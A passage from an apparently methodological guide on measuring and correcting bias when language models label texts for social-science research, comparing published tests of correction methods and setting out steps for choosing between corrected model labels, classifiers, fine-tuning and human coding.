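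Mehrotra and colleagues recommend checking whether the model's errors differ between groups before applying the method, which relies on such differences. They found no reliable difference in a set of ironic posts or a set of tweets about Brexit, so they didn't apply it to either.

### A comparison of 21 remedies

Other researchers doubt that correction is worthwhile. Baumann and colleagues, whose tests showed how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions, also tried 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels to prevent this. They chose texts for human labelling at random, by the model's low confidence, or with a program that predicted the model's errors. They then used the human labels alone, combined them with the model's labels without correction, or combined them and corrected the estimate. When combining labels, they chose the language model at random, always used GPT-4o, or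 picked the model that did best on the human-labelled texts.

With only 100 human labels and no model labels, about 10% of the tests found a difference where the full set of human labels showed none. With the uncorrected mixtures, 30% to 38% did. The method from Gligorić and colleagues lowered the rate to about the intended 5% with 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also lowered it considerably.

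But the corrections raised the rate of missed or reversed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixtures. When 1,000 human labels were available, using them alone gave the best balance of false positives and misses, and lowered the overall risk of a wrong conclusion to about 20%. Choosing the best model on the human-labelled texts instead of always using GPT-4o lowered the risk by only about 4 percentage points.

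The 60-point figure overstates the disadvantage of correction because an uncorrected mixture treats thousands of doubtful labels as certain. In the housing example, the 20,000 uncorrected labels would rarely miss a real gap, but only because they would almost always show a significant gap whether or not one existed. With 200 human labels per group, the corrected estimate would detect a real gap of 10 points (30% against 40%) about 84% of the time and a real gap of 5 points about 32% of the time. The human labels alone would detect these gaps about 56% and 19% of the time.

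Baumann and colleagues suggest an uncorrected mixture for studies where missing a real effect is worse than finding a false one, such as replications. This advice is risky because a successful replication is weak evidence for the original finding if the labels produce a difference in a third of the cases where there is none.

### Evidence more favourable to correction

In theory, a well-weighted correction should do at least as well as the human labels alone, and other tests mostly support this. Egami and colleagues estimated how common each label was in 17 of the datasets from Ziems and colleagues, using 100 human labels and Flan-UL2, an older open model. The table shows seven of these datasets, and its last three columns give the typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points.

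| Task | Model's accuracy (%) | Model-only 95% intervals that contained the true share (%) | Error: model alone | Error: human labels alone | Error: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6 | 0.6 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70.3 | 67.2 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Figurative language | 64.0 | 41.2 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Toxicity | 56.6 | 0.0 | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Ideology of news articles | 40.3 | 4.3 | 10.8 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
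| Empathy | 39.8 | 0.0 | 24.8 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Type of veiled hate speech | 35.9 | 17.4 | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

The corrected intervals contained the true share 94% to 96% of the time on these tasks. For emotion, the uncorrected estimate was slightly closer to the truth on average, but its intervals missed the true share a third of the time. Correction never increased the error compared with using the human labels alone, though the improvement was tiny for the weaker models' tasks. Even for misinformation, it was only equivalent to having about 135 human labels instead of 100. According to Ziems and colleagues, with just 25 human labels the method's intervals contained the true share more than 86% of the time on every task, which is impressive for so few labels but well short of the intended 95%.

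Ludwig and colleagues tested regressions on descriptions of bills in the US Congress, asking, for example, whether a bill's topic was related to its sponsor's party. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills, using human labels for 250 and labels from four GPT models for the rest. The corrected intervals contained the correct value about 95% of the time. The corrected estimates also had a smaller average error than estimates from the human labels alone, for every combination of topic, sponsor trait, model and prompt. Results were similar with 125 human labels.

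*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two main methods, design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference, on four datasets of short English or German texts. On average, both gave estimates closer to those from a fully human-labelled dataset than the human labels alone did. Design-based supervised learning usually did better, but on a misinformation dataset it did worse than the human labels alone at every number of labels tested. The researchers could not explain why. They started at 200 human labels because the methods became unstable with fewer.

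Gligorić and colleagues also asked the language model how confident it was and had people label more of the texts it was less sure about. This reduced the number of human labels needed by over 25% in studies of politeness, stance and media bias. The model's confidence was informative in all three studies, but it isn't always, as Jev's confident mistakes on empathy showed. Misleading confidence would waste some human labels but wouldn't bias the result, because the formula accounts for each text's chance of selection.

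Several things may explain why Baumann and colleagues found less benefit from correction. Their collections had at most 10,000 texts, and the human labels could cover up to 70% of a collection, which left little for the model to add. They also divided their tasks into 250 yes-or-no labels, many of them rare, and 100 texts may contain only one or two examples of a rare label. They counted significant results, while the other teams mainly measured the size of the error. Nobody has tested these explanations separately. Both bodies of evidence indicate that researchers shouldn't use uncorrected labels to test hypotheses, and that no correction makes up for having very few human labels.

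None of these tests corrected a comparison between writers from a well-represented group and a poorly represented one. The formula should work there too if the human labels are sound, but it will probably improve precision least for the poorly represented group, which most needs the improvement.

### Improving the labels instead

Correction fixes an estimate but leaves the individual labels unchanged. A researcher who needs better labels, or whose model is too weak to add anything, has to change the method. The label counts in the table are rough guides because they depend on the task and on how rare the label is.

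| Method | Human labels needed | Main cost | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model and correct the estimate | About 200 or more per group, chosen at random | Labelling the sample | Percentages, group comparisons and regressions on large collections |
| Rewrite the codebook with local experts | A few dozen to find the problems, then a new validation sample | The experts' time | Mistakes caused by vague definitions or local meanings |
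| Train a supervised classifier | Several hundred to several thousand, plus a validation sample | Labelling and some programming | Large or growing collections with a settled codebook |
| Fine-tune a language model | Similar | Labelling, programming and computing power | The same, when a simple classifier can't interpret the texts |
| Human coding only | Every text, or a random sample | Coders' time | Small collections, and interviews that need close interpretation |

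Rewriting the codebook is the easiest change and worth trying first. A local expert might add that a blunt request isn't angry unless the tenant blames someone, and supply real examples. But the results are hard to predict, since examples helped GPT-4o far more with hate speech in Twi than in Hausa. The new instructions also need to contain local knowledge, because merely naming Singapore in the prompt didn't help GPT-4.

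A supervised classifier learns from the population's own texts, which probably helped iQual beat ChatGPT on the Rohingya interviews. It also gives researchers less room for manipulation, as Baumann and colleagues note, because rewording a prompt creates a new annotator in seconds, while retraining a classifier takes longer. But a classifier trained mostly on one group's texts may do badly on another's. Egami and colleagues explain that its labels can also bias a regression, just as a language model's can, so estimates based on them need correcting too. Researchers can use the same random sample of human labels for both training and correction by training on some parts and correcting on the others in turn.

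Fine-tuning means continuing a language model's training on labelled examples of the task. It makes sense when meaning depends on context that a small classifier would miss. More text from a community can't replace labelled examples, as Latimer's false detections of anger in African American English showed.

Human coding often takes less time than people expect. If a complaint takes a minute to label, labeling 200 in each of two groups takes less than seven hours. Those labels alone would measure the gap between the groups to within 9 points, and correction would narrow this to 6.6 points with almost no extra work. Getting within 3 points would take about 970 labels per group with correction (32 hours) or 1,790 without it (60 hours). For hour-long interviews, the same reduction in labels could decide whether a study is possible.

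### Choosing between them

A researcher can make the choice in this order:

1. **Decide whether the study needs individual labels or an estimate.** Correction is no use for picking out interviews to quote or messages to remove. For those, people should check the model's choices, plus a random sample of what it left out.
2. **Count each group's texts.** If a group has only a few hundred, people should label all of them.
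3. **Run a pilot.** People who know the population label about 50 random texts per group and read the ones on which the model disagrees. If many of the mistakes have the same cause, the researcher rewrites the codebook and tests it on new texts.
4. **Work out what the model adds in each group.** If the correlation between its labels and the human ones is below about 0.5, a human label is worth less than 1.35 labels, and the money may be better spent on a classifier or more human coding. The answer can differ between groups. A study can use corrected labels for one group and human labels alone for another, because both estimate what careful human coders would have found.
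5. **Fix the number of human labels in advance.** The researcher calculates how many each group needs for a useful confidence interval, usually more where the model is weaker, then draws a new random sample and records each text's chance of selection. An expert settles some of the labels, including some on which the coders agreed.
6. **Report three estimates for each group:** from the model alone, from the human labels alone and after correction. The corrected estimate is the result if the sample was random and large enough. If it is far from the estimate based on human labels alone, the researcher should look for a mistake in the sampling or the code before interpreting either.
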